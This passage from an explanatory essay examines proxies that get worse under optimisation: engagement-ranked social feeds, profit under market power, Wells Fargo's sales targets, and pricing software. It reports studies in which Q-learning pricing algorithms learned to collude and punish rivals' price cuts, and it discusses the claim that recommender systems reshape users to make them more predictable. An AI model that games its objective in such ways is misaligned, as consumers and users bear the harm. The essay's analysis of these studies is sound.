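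The algorithm also selected angrier tweets (by 0.47 SD) and more tweets that were hostile to the other political side (by 0.24 SD). An earlier version of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that 62% of political tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Readers felt angrier and slightly happier after reading the algorithm's tweets, and they thought worse of their political opponents.

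Tweets from political opponents made up 16% of the political tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline and 11% in the chronological one, which doesn't fit the common idea that algorithms hide the other side from users. The share from the user's own side hardly changed, at 50% and 48% respectively.

Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. If users' goal is to see what they say they want, engagement failed as a proxy for political tweets, because ranking by it made the selection worse. Across the whole timeline, though, the algorithm served that goal slightly better than no ranking.

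The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling past them. Survey answers are a proxy too, because people may say they want whatever sounds respectable. This bias could exaggerate the gap, but it wouldn't easily explain why participants were content with the algorithm's other choices.

### Values on X

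In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's X feeds with what they care about in life. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers used these labels to calculate which values made a post more likely to appear in the person's algorithmic "For You" feed.

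The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the values are identical and −1 if they are reversed. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so most people seem to have chosen accounts that suited them. The correlation with the values the algorithm promoted was −0.15, meaning that the posts it picked from those accounts tended to express values the user cared less about.

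To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at what people did with the posts they saw. The table shows how well different sets of posts matched people's values.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats often replied to things that didn't. Although replies were only 6.8% of the recorded actions, X's published code suggests that a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score if every other action counted the same as a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm learns to show them more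 of them, and they argue with those too.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people in a single day. If 6.8% of these were replies, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies. The posts the algorithm chose matched Democrats' values even less well than their own replies did, so their replies are probably not the full explanation. The algorithm may also have learned from everyone's behaviour, and posts that were popular across X tended to suit Republicans better.

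The split between the parties appeared again in a second study, where the correlation for promoted posts was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. So the claim that X's feed works against its users' values is well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

Valuing something is also different from wanting to read about it. Someone who cares most about helping others may still open X to follow football. Milli and colleagues asked people directly whether they wanted to see particular tweets, so their audit is the better evidence on whether users get what they want.

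### Does better prediction widen the gap?

Stanford University's press summary of Epstein's research, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, makes the stronger claim that as an algorithm gets better at interpreting users' behaviour, its choices move further from what users value. If true, this would be direct evidence that a proxy gets worse as the system optimising it becomes more capable.

Epstein and colleagues examined X's algorithm during one autumn and did not compare a better predictor with a worse one. They wrote that future work must test the proposed feedback loop causally, and Epstein described the study as observational in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The summary reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table suggest the opposite.

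The weights a feed gives to predicted engagement may matter more than the quality of the predictions. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait". According to Bier, X then made a predicted reply count 15 times as much if the post came from a friend, which reduced ragebait tenfold. If that is right, X fixed much of the problem by changing how much predicted replies counted, without making its predictions any worse.

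To test the Stanford claim, a company would have to give one group a weaker algorithm and a similar group a stronger one, then ask both what they wanted. Netflix has done the first part. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment on about 8.6 million subscribers in early 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the original recommendation system while the other received every improvement. The researchers used the experiment to study how concentrated viewing was on particular titles. A social network could use the same design to test whether people get more of what they say they want when predictions improve.

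### Elections on Facebook, Instagram and X

A gap between what people engage with and what they say they want does not necessarily change their politics. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to test the effects of changing people's feeds. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

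Another experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. It followed 23,377 Facebook users for three months from late September 2020. Again, the researchers found no effect on polarisation. Experiments that cut down on reshared posts or removed political advertisements had similar results.

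Facebook was changing its ordinary feed at the time. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that the company introduced temporary emergency measures after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, so the comparison with a chronological feed may make Facebook's usual algorithm look better at limiting misinformation than it was.

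A more basic problem is that most participants had been using ranked feeds for years. If the algorithm had already influenced them, turning it off for a few months might not reverse that. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off, which was possible because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

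The table shows the average effect of each switch, in standard deviations, compared with people who did not switch. Asterisks mark effects statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on X | 0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11* | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08* | 0.00 |
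| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12* | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | 0.03 | 0.01 |

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more active and moved to the right on current issues. For example, 41% of them had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. But the switch did not make people identify more strongly with a party or dislike their opponents more, and the researchers detected no effect on well-being.

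Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations (SD) to the right on an index of all the political questions, but turning it off for people who had started with it did not move them back. They moved another 0.02 SD to the right, with a margin of error of about 0.04 SD, which rules out a reversal of 0.12 SD for this group. The lack of a reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because this group was three times as large as the group that started without the algorithm.

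The accounts that people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. Users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who turn the algorithm off still follow these accounts, so they still see their posts in the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm than in those of people who had not.

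Nature Asia's press release *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) overstates the findings when it reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues inferred persistence from two different groups, and people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to what they see. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference between the groups, but it could not account for traits such as a desire for control. Switching the same people to the algorithmic feed and back would settle the question.

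It is also unclear whether maximising engagement caused the rightward shift on X. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the algorithm favoured popular material. But Gauthier and colleagues warn that its effects also depend on what the platform's owner wants. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company, which suggests that his ownership isn't the full explanation. Only some people would consider a shift to the right a harm. The finding that activity rose with no detectable change in well-being is more useful for the proxy argument.

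### Bluesky and the perception of hostility

Researchers who study X or Facebook cannot see exactly how the company's algorithm works, and the company may change it during the experiment. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues used this to run an experiment during the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second was chronological, and the third limited the influence of extreme users.

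Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. For political posts alone, the rise after the election was 57.3%, according to the Kellogg Insight article *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Users of the engagement feed also came to overestimate how hostile people in their network were to the other party.

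Users also misjudged what others thought of toxic posts, though the two accounts disagree about how. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic language than it was. In that account, Brady suggests that toxic posts often provoke arguments, which make it look as if everyone disapproves. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with the fact that both accounts describe the result as a surprise.

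In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed did not significantly change how often people posted, liked or shared. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports different results from four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated network. Engagement ranking made people overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content, and this was associated with a greater intention to post it themselves. It is easier to say you would post something in a simulation than to post it in front of your real followers, so the Bluesky result is better evidence about behaviour. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment's eight weeks may be too short for habits to change.

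### YouTube

Much of the early worry about recommendations concerned YouTube, which critics accused of leading viewers step by step to extreme videos. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on radicalisation, mentions an audit that found the site often guided viewers of milder "alt-lite" channels to "alt-right" ones. Other evidence suggests that after YouTube changed its algorithm around 2019, it began to direct viewers towards mainstream media instead. Researchers who disagree about YouTube may therefore be describing different versions of its algorithm.

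An audit can show what YouTube recommends, but not whether the recommendations cause people to watch extreme videos or change their minds. Milli and colleagues note that many viewers reach extreme channels through links on other sites or their own subscriptions. To isolate the effect of recommendations, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran naturalistic experiments with recommendations that imitated a filter bubble, and found that short-term exposure had only limited effects on polarisation. This is probably the best causal evidence on YouTube so far, and it is evidence against the idea that recommendations quickly make viewers extreme. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of watching every evening for three years.

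### Lasting change, and what remains of Russell's claim

When people behave differently for weeks after an experiment, a change in the algorithm may be the cause, rather than a change in the people. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increases persisted for weeks after the experiment ended.

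Luo and colleagues explain this by what the recommendation system learned. The campaign showed people content that the system would not normally have recommended to them, and many liked it. The system then updated its estimate of their preferences and kept recommending that content. On this account, the viewers' tastes may not have changed.

Similarly, an X user who discovers an activist through the algorithm, follows them and keeps reading their posts has a different feed, and perhaps different opinions about Ukraine. These changes don't show that the user now wants different things or is easier to predict.

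The evidence on Russell's claim is mixed. What users engage with differs from what they say they want, especially in politics. The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change opinions on current issues, and weaker evidence that the change lasts. But the experiments on Meta's platforms, X and YouTube give little support to the idea that algorithms quickly make people more partisan or more hostile to their opponents.

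The most distinctive part of Russell's claim, that algorithms change people because predictable users click more, remains largely untested. The experiments measured opinions, feelings and activity, not how accurately a system can predict someone's clicks. A direct test would check whether the same model predicts clicks more accurately for people who have spent months on a ranked feed than for similar people who have not. To show that incentives caused any difference, researchers would also have to compare algorithms that maximise the next click with ones that maximise clicks over months.

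### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues tried the obvious remedy for a gap between engagement and stated preferences, which is to rank by stated preferences. Using the tweets they had already collected, they scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it. They built a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty.

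The new timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and its tweets made readers happier, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other side. This might satisfy someone who wants users to get what they ask for, but it would not satisfy someone who wants citizens to understand their opponents.

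Many tweets had tied scores, and Milli and colleagues had broken the ties at random. When they favoured the less hostile tweet instead, hostility fell sharply, users saw no more tweets from their own side than before, and their preferences were satisfied just as well. However, the researchers had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from could probably find more from political opponents that a user would welcome.

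A company would also need a lot of stated preferences, and few users fill in surveys. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that needs less input from users. They set a weight for each basic value, and a program ranks posts by the values the posts express. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. Epstein, who worked on the X study, told 404 Media that feeds like these could create "value echo chambers", in which people see only their own values reflected.

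### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Other researchers have ranked posts by what they think would be good for society. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* by running a competition for new ranking algorithms and testing three of the entries along with two designs of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The final sample had 9,386 American users, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' own rankings.

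Two of the algorithms reordered posts and comments. One moved up those that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced some with posts that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would find valuable. The last added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

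Across all five, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This gap has been widening by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction is equivalent to about two and a half years of growth. Part of it came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some would not consider an improvement.

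An effect this small could be due to chance, particularly since the researchers tested ten main outcomes. But two similar experiments found reductions of 2.1 and 0.96 points, which makes chance less likely. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

With the reordered feeds, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A company that already ranks posts to maximise time on its site should lose time when someone else reorders them, so X was either aiming for something other than time or not very good at maximising it. Either way, X could have had a less divisive feed without losing viewing time.

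Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. The decline came mainly from the algorithms that added news and challenged stereotypes, perhaps because news is often unpleasant and because these posts replaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. The algorithm that moved insults and outrage down reduced hostility by 0.042 SD without significantly worsening users' experiences, so it looks like the best of the five. However, the differences between the five were small, and this one was not clearly better than the version that left insults where they were.

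Whether these results are good again depends on whose goal we consider. Hostility between parties fell slightly, as the researchers wanted. Users who wanted an enjoyable half hour were slightly worse off on average, while X's owners got more of the users' time.

### Turning down the loudest users

Brady's third feed on Bluesky reduced the influence of a small number of extreme users, who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. People on this feed saw less outrage and toxic content than those on the engagement feed. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more.

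It is unclear how much of the fall in toxic posts came from limiting extreme users, because descriptions of the feed conflict. According to Kellogg Insight, the algorithm made no decisions about content and only reduced the visibility of the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies. If so, the fall suggests that those accounts write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. According to Northwestern University, the algorithm also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely, which would by itself reduce the number of toxic posts in the feed.

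Under either description, the enjoyment result shows that users can enjoy a feed more even though it contains less of what attracts the most engagement. We would expect this if engagement is a poor proxy for enjoyment. The result applies only to the period after the election, when the engagement feed was at its most political.

### One size and one feed at a time

All of these experiments compare rankings on a platform of a given size. They can show that engagement ranking is worse than some alternative today, but not that it was better when the platform was small or that growth made it worse. The Bluesky experiment suggests that part of the problem can arise without a large platform, because an engagement feed built for a few hundred people on a fairly small network amplified outrage within weeks.

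Like Facebook's own tests before its 2018 change, the experiments alter only a few people's feeds, so publishers have little reason to adapt. Suppose an angry post reaches 10% of a publisher's followers under the usual ranking and 4% under a calmer one, while a thoughtful post reaches 6% under both. If researchers give the calmer ranking to 1% of followers, the angry post still reaches 9.94% and the publisher keeps writing angry posts. The thoughtful post does better only once more than two-thirds of followers have the calmer ranking. Even a carefully run experiment on 1% of users would miss this effect.

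Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms would do more good if a whole platform adopted them, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. They may be right, but a score for compassion or curiosity is also a proxy. Publishers had no reason to exploit it during the six-month experiment. If it determined what millions of people saw, some would learn to write posts that sounded compassionate to a language model but were as divisive as before.

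Adaptation also affects the feeds that researchers use for comparison. By 2023, people on Twitter had had years to learn which tweets got attention, and the algorithm had influenced whom they followed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that both had already shaped the chronological timeline. Comparing it with the ranked timeline could therefore understate the effect of engagement ranking on Twitter as a whole.

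To measure these wider effects, a platform could change the ranking for entire countries, or for 5% of users in some cities and 95% in others. If publishers adapt to what most of their audience sees, posts should change in the places where nearly everyone has the new ranking. Comparing them with posts from the other places would help separate the effect of a bad score from the effect of how many people's feeds it ranks.

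## Profit as a proxy for value to society

Many companies rank posts by engagement because they expect engagement to bring in money. Profit is itself a proxy for something the public wants, which is for firms to make things that are worth more to buyers than they cost to produce.

### When profit tracks value

According to the first welfare theorem, if markets are complete and perfectly competitive, voluntary trade between self-interested people leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved the theorem's modern form in the 1950s, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat it as a result about alignment.

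Markets are complete if people can trade everything they care about, including goods for future delivery and effects on third parties, such as smoke. Perfect competition requires that deals cost nothing to make, that everyone has the same information and that no buyer or seller can influence prices. No real economy meets all these conditions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a fair outcome, because an economy in which one person owns almost everything can be Pareto efficient. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the market gives little weight to people who start with little.

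Suppose that at a price of P dollars, buyers want 100 − P units of some product, and that any of a great many firms can make a unit for $20. Competition pushes the price down to $20, and buyers take 80 units. The first unit is worth almost $100 to its buyer and the last is worth $20, so buyers gain $40 per unit on average, or $3,200 altogether. Total surplus is the buyers' gain plus the firms' profits, which are zero here. (It is only a rough measure of what the public wants, because it counts a dollar the same whether it goes to a millionaire or to someone who can barely pay the rent.)

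In a competitive market where a good costs $20 to make and sells for $20, a small firm can't gain by charging $21, because its customers would go elsewhere. But if it finds a way to make the good for $18, it earns $2 on each unit, and society saves $2 worth of labour and materials. Its profit equals what it adds to total surplus.

Profit is a good proxy for value to society only if buyers know what they are getting. A small garage may make more money by replacing sound parts. Competition protects buyers from harms they can see, but customers who can't tell that the parts didn't need replacing won't leave.

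### Market power

If one firm buys all the others, raising its price by a dollar loses it one sale instead of all of them. Its profit is (P − 20)(100 − P), which is highest at a price of $60. At that price it sells 40 units and earns $1,600, while the buyers' gain falls to $800. Total surplus falls by $800 to $2,400, because the firm doesn't make the other 40 units, which would have been worth $800 more to buyers than they cost to make.

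The table adds two cases in between, using a standard model in which each firm chooses how much to make and takes the others' output as given.

| Firms | Price | Units sold | Combined profit | Buyers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | $20 | 80 | $0 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| 7 | $30 | 70 | $700 | $2,450 | $3,150 |
| 3 | $40 | 60 | $1,200 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| 1 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 |

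The firms pursue profit equally hard in every row. With seven firms, their combined profit is $700 higher than under perfect competition, and society loses only $50. When three firms become one, combined profit rises by $400 and society loses another $600. Profit stops being a good proxy for value to society as each firm's reach grows, and most of the damage occurs when few firms remain.

How well profit measures a firm's value to society depends on the firm's share of its market, which can differ a lot from its size. The only pharmacy in a remote village is tiny but can set its prices fairly freely. A supermarket chain with a thousand shops may have a rival across the road from most of them.

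### Influence over the rules

Large firms may also be able to change the law. The AI researcher Paul Christiano forecasts that corporations will come to make their profits partly through regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it is supposed to oversee.

In the example, suppose a licensing rule would keep newcomers out and let the existing firms raise the price from $20 to $30. A firm with 1% of the market would gain $7, and a firm with half of it would gain $350. If lobbying for the rule costs $100, only the large firm would gain by paying for it by itself. Society would lose the $50 of surplus, plus whatever the lobbyists could have done with their time.

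There is good evidence that lobbying can be profitable. In 2004 Congress let American companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate for a limited period. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that companies that had lobbied for the tax break saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. Political connections are also worth money. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office.

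Neither finding shows that a regulator was captured or that the public ended up worse off. The tax figure also comes from a successful campaign, and the money companies waste on failed campaigns gets little attention. Small businesses can gain influence too. Dentists and taxi owners have won rules against competitors by organising, with each business contributing a little. Larger firms have more reason to lobby, but I know of no size at which firms shift sharply from serving customers to seeking influence.

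### Harms that only add up

Pollution is different, because the harm it causes isn't reflected in a firm's profit, whatever the firm's size. A firm pollutes more as it produces more, but its profit was just as poor a measure of that harm when it was small.

Sometimes the damage grows faster than output. A river may break down the waste from one tannery but not from fifty. In such cases, profit becomes a worse proxy for value to society as the industry grows, even if each tannery is small.

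Market power can even reduce this kind of harm. If each unit in the example causes $40 of smoke damage to the neighbours, the full cost of a unit is $60. Competitive firms still make 80 units, and the $3,200 of damage cancels the whole surplus. The monopolist makes only 40, which leaves a surplus of $800 after the damage. This is the best possible output because the monopolist's price happens to equal the full cost of $60.

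### Paying for one task out of several

A large firm can't just tell its staff to maximise profit. A bank clerk, for example, doesn't know how one conversation affects the bank's accounts, so managers set narrower targets. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for one task makes the worker put more effort into it, but it can also draw effort away from the others.

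Take a banker who sells accounts and also helps customers with their problems. The bank can count the accounts but not the help. If we leave out the banker's dislike of uncertain pay, the best bonus per sale in Holmström and Milgrom's model is

b = v − k × h.

Here v is what another sale is worth to the bank, h is what an hour of help is worth, and k is the number of hours of help the banker gives up for each extra sale. Suppose v is $30 and h is $40. If k is 0.5, the best bonus is $10. A larger bonus would bring in more sales but leave the bank worse off. If k is 1, the formula gives −$10, so the bank should pay no bonus.

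Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be best even when one task is easy to measure, as long as people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Counting sales more accurately would not change this conclusion, because the problem is that nobody counts the help people give.

Another solution is to sell the whole business to the worker. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a worker who pays a lump sum and then keeps all the returns has a strong incentive to make good decisions. But the worker must have enough money and be willing to bear the risk, and most bank clerks don't meet both conditions.

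### Wells Fargo's sales targets

From 1998, the American bank Wells Fargo relied increasingly on "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. It presented the rising average number of products per household to investors as proof of success. It also said that it sold people only what they needed, but in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Justice Department, it admitted that its practice was very different.

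By about 2010, many Wells Fargo customers already had the products they wanted, and people in various parts of the bank thought the sales targets were far too high to meet honestly. Senior managers still raised the targets nearly every year until 2013. According to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo, staff called them "50/50 plans" because the bank expected only half of its regions to meet them. Managers ranked branches daily, and some phoned their staff several times a day to ask about sales.

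Thousands of employees responded by cheating. They forged signatures, opened accounts without permission and invented PINs to activate debit cards. They also got around the bank's checks. When a new account needed a deposit before it counted as a sale, employees moved money from the customer's other accounts. When a bill-payment service needed a payment, they encouraged customers to make a token one. Some replaced customers' phone numbers or email addresses, which kept the bank's satisfaction surveys from reaching them.

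Consultants for the directors measured the share of new current and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. As the targets got harder to meet, this share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The bank then slowed the growth of its targets, and the share rose, passing 95% by 2016. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 2007 to a peak in late 2013 and then fell.

Quality fell as pressure rose and recovered as the pressure eased, which is better evidence than a decline alone. But the bank also began to police sales more closely after a newspaper exposed practices in Los Angeles in 2013, which could explain part of the recovery. The deposit figures are also imperfect because employees were faking deposits.

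The bank raised its daily sales targets every January in a campaign called "Jump into January". In every year from 2008, the share of new accounts that received deposits was lower in January than in the average month. Some bankers held back accounts in December so that they would count in January, but that alone wouldn't explain why customers left a larger share of January's accounts empty.

The bank estimated that its employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised between May 2011 and July 2015, according to an order by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2016), a federal regulator. About 85,000 of these accounts incurred fees, totalling roughly $2 million, or $24 each. Including credit cards, the CFPB put the total at more than two million accounts. Customers can easily miss losses this small and scattered, which may be one reason they didn't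 leave in large numbers.

Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. For years its leaders blamed dishonest individuals, but the directors concluded that the root cause was the bank's sales culture and performance management. Employees who had cheated mentioned pressure from managers more often than bonuses. The threat of dismissal is also an incentive, so this partly fits Holmström and Milgrom's result, but employees in their model only neglect unmeasured tasks and don't commit forgery.

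The bank's record is fairly strong evidence that a proxy can get worse under pressure. Most new accounts in 2005 received deposits, which suggests that customers wanted many of them. A first savings account is useful but a fourth rarely is, so the same target became harder to meet honestly as sales went up. Later pressure doesn't explain all of the cheating, though. The bank fired a group of employees in Colorado for it in 2002, and in 2004 an internal investigator called it a "growing plague".

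Using sales targets eventually hurt Wells Fargo's owners as well as its customers. The bank paid $185 million in fines in 2016 and abolished its product sales targets that year. It paid a further $3 billion in 2020, as the Justice Department announced in *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. The Federal Reserve removed a limit on the bank's size in 2025 and ended its own enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

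### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A firm can also let a program set its prices to maximise profit directly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests what happens when competing firms all do this. Each program uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps updating its estimates of the long-term profit from each possible price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

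The programs set prices for simulated firms over many rounds. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again.

The example above shows why such punishment works. Suppose two firms each charge $60 and earn $800 per round. If one cuts its price to $59, it takes all 41 sales and earns $1,599, a gain of $799. But if its rival charges $20 in the next round, neither firm makes a profit, and the first firm loses the $800 it would otherwise have earned, so one round of punishment wipes out its gain.

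Calvano and colleagues got similar results when they changed the number of firms, made costs or demand unequal, or added uncertainty. Competition between several sellers may therefore protect buyers less than the table suggests. However, Q-learning usually needs a very large number of rounds, and real markets change while a program is learning. In a separate article, Calvano and colleagues say that algorithmic collusion is a real risk but that its seriousness is still hard to assess.

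Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted the software but not when only one had. Stations without a local competitor didn't raise their margins after adopting it, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations to run better. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, so they may have misclassified some.

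### RealPage and apartment rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, limited rent cuts and helped the landlords align their prices.

The alleged harm depends heavily on how many landlords follow the pricing recommendations. If one landlord in a city follows a recommendation to charge more, tenants can rent from someone else, but they have fewer cheap alternatives when many landlords follow similar recommendations. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in three of the state's metropolitan areas, WSOC-TV reports. Greystar, one of the landlords in the federal case, manages more than 820,000 units, according to Courthouse News.

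The evidence on rents is less clear. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. But rents might have risen without the software, and one landlord's increases aren't enough to estimate by how much. RealPage's lawyer said that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

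In an academic study, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found some evidence for both sides. Buildings that used pricing software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, as we would expect if the software helped landlords respond to demand. But they also found signs of coordination between landlords who used it.

Most of the litigation has ended in settlements. A judge approved the federal one in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, but it must stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents, train its models only on data at least 12 months old, and remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts.

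Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that another federal court approved settlements between renters and a group of defendants in October 2026. The settlement fund is $359,925,000, and the defendants deny the allegations. Some government cases have continued separately. In July 2026, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge. Because the main cases settled, they did not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

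### Markets that work better as they grow

Markets are also the best example of a proxy incentive working at large scale. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices carry information no central planner could collect. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to other metals, though few know about the mine. By protecting their own profits, they save tin for the uses where it is hardest to replace. With more buyers and sellers, prices can reflect more of the knowledge scattered among them.

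Larger markets also make it easier to find a good match. If there is a 1% chance that any given employer suits a worker with an unusual skill, that worker has about a 10% chance of finding at least one match in a town with 10 employers and a 99% chance in a city with 500. Markets with many participants, which economists call thick, also make it easier to walk away from a bad deal.

Large firms often have lower costs too. Suppose the monopolist in the example can make a unit for $5 instead of $20. It charges $52.50, and total surplus is about $3,384, more than the $3,200 under competition among small firms. Buyers' share still falls from $3,200 to about $1,128. But if seven large firms compete with costs of $5 a unit, the price drops to about $16.90 and buyers' share is about $3,455, more than they got from the small firms.

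A market moves closer to the conditions of the welfare theorem as it gains traders, but further from them as one firm's share grows. The hard cases are industries in which a firm's unit costs keep falling as it grows, which leaves room for only a few efficient firms.

People also repair bad incentives. Dissatisfied customers leave, rivals advertise their honesty, and employees refuse to do things they find shameful. Courts and regulators step in when that is not enough. At Wells Fargo, regional managers objected to the sales targets, journalists exposed the cheating, the Los Angeles city attorney sued, and regulators fined the bank. Problems that people fix early rarely become famous, so a list of scandals makes profit look like a worse proxy than it is.

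Fixing a bad proxy can be slow, however. Senior managers at the bank knew about the cheating as early as 2002, but the sales targets lasted until 2016. In 2015, the bank's main regulator received information that understated both the pressure on staff and the extent of the problem. A large organisation can hide problems more easily, and here the people who benefited from the sales targets also controlled much of the evidence against them.

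### What contracts leave unsaid

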